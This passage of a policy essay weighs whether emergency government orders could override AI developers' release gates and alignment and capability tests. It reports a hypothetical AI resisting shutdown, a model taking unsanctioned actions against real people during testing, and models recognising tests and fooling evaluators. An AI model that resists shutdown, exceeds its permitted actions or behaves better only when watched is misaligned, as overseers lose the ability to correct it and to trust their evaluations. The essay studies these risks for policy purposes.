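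*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, also revises the hopeful ending. It raises the possibility that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight", and it gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind, so a pause would put its lead at greater risk. If Agent-4 would resist a shutdown, a committee that kept using it for a few more months might not get a second chance to stop it.

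Thomas Larsen, a co-author, now wants governments to avoid that choice. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

### The gates that companies set for themselves

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its release gates, a "voluntary framework". Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the third new version in about ten weeks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The company can make a gate stricter or weaker without anyone's permission.

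The leading developers' safety policies have also let competitors' actions influence their own safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm beforehand that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy let the company consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's promise to pause if its own safeguards weren't ready.

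These clauses have a reasonable basis. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a careful company that holds back may protect nobody and only lose customers. But two companies could each lower their standards because the other had. A company also has to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, which would be hardest in an emergency. Suppose intelligence officials told OpenAI in a classified briefing that a Chinese laboratory had abandoned its safety tests. OpenAI would have no good way to check, and it might find it hard to explain to the public why it had adjusted its own standards.

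Amodei wants to take the decision away from individual companies. He hopes Anthropic's delay will encourage competitors to support a wider halt, and he favors a law that would stop developers from training or deploying a new model until they had suitable safeguards. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests that a federal AI center could decide when a pause is necessary.

### Would a government order override a gate?

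A company's own policy gives it no right to refuse a valid federal order. If Congress keeps the main powers of the Defense Production Act (DPA) in force, a company that receives a rated order for a model that hasn't yet passed its release gate would probably have one best defense, which is that it doesn't supply the model yet. The Commerce Department can override that objection. The defense would be more convincing than it was for Claude, which was already on sale, but it would weaken once the company had given the model to a few trusted partners.

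The California and New York laws make these promises somewhat firmer, because they require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But a valid federal order would probably override a conflicting state law, and the DPA shields a company from penalties for obeying. A release gate would be much safer from suspension if Congress wrote it into federal law and stated that a DPA order could not set it aside.

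Officials might not need an order, because a developer that wanted to help could revise its framework, or rely on a clause about competitors, and supply the model voluntarily. That would be legal as long as the company published the change when state law required it, and courts would have no government order to review.

### Do the tests catch enough to matter?

If today's tests would miss a misaligned model anyway, suspending them for a few months would reduce safety very little. Good evidence supports this objection, some of it from people who want better tests.

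In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

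The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but asked for no redactions.

Other evidence also suggests that *c* is low. Anthropic's own tests did not stop it from releasing Mythos 5 to trusted partners in June 2026. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August the company disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. It also acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often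 than it believes, and a model that knows it is being tested can behave better than usual.

On this evidence, *c* and *h* are small for current models, so *q* is tiny. If a president waived an alignment test today in a real emergency, the waiver would probably not lead to harm from a misaligned AI.

But METR's reassurance depends on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the president would know that only because other tests had measured their capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

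Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score too well for the results to reveal much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly while becoming harder to measure. If a government also suspended capability tests, its models could become dangerous without its knowledge.

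By Anthropic's own argument, skipping the alignment assessment would also leave little protection. The company gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training that deliberately produces bad behavior, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of those models. Only the assessment looks directly at how the current models behave. If the company has missed such misalignment, it thinks its other defenses are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

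The usual reply to the objection, that tests will matter more as models improve, holds only if testers roughly keep up with the models. A more capable model can do more damage, which raises *h*, but it may also be better at fooling its testers, which lowers *c*. Suppose *h* rises from 1% to 20% while *c* falls from 20% to 5%. With *m* still at 5%, *q* rises from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000, so skipping the test becomes five times as dangerous. If *c* falls to 0.5% instead, *q* drops to one in 20,000, and the test is less useful than before even though the model is far more dangerous.

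They have a chance to, since *c* depends partly on who does the testing. Anthropic has given several outside evaluators, including METR, employee-like access to its models. If an emergency left time for only one kind of test, a government should keep the capability tests, because they indicate how much the other tests matter.

Anthropic also plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. In *AI 2027*, things go wrong at a similar point, when OpenBrain lets Agent-4 design its successor. Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so OpenBrain would forgo about four years of progress if it paused for a month-long test. No developer has reported anything like that pace. But even at a tenth of it, a month-long test would delay about five months of ordinary progress, and officials who feared a rival would be under much more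 pressure to skip the test just as the models were becoming more dangerous.
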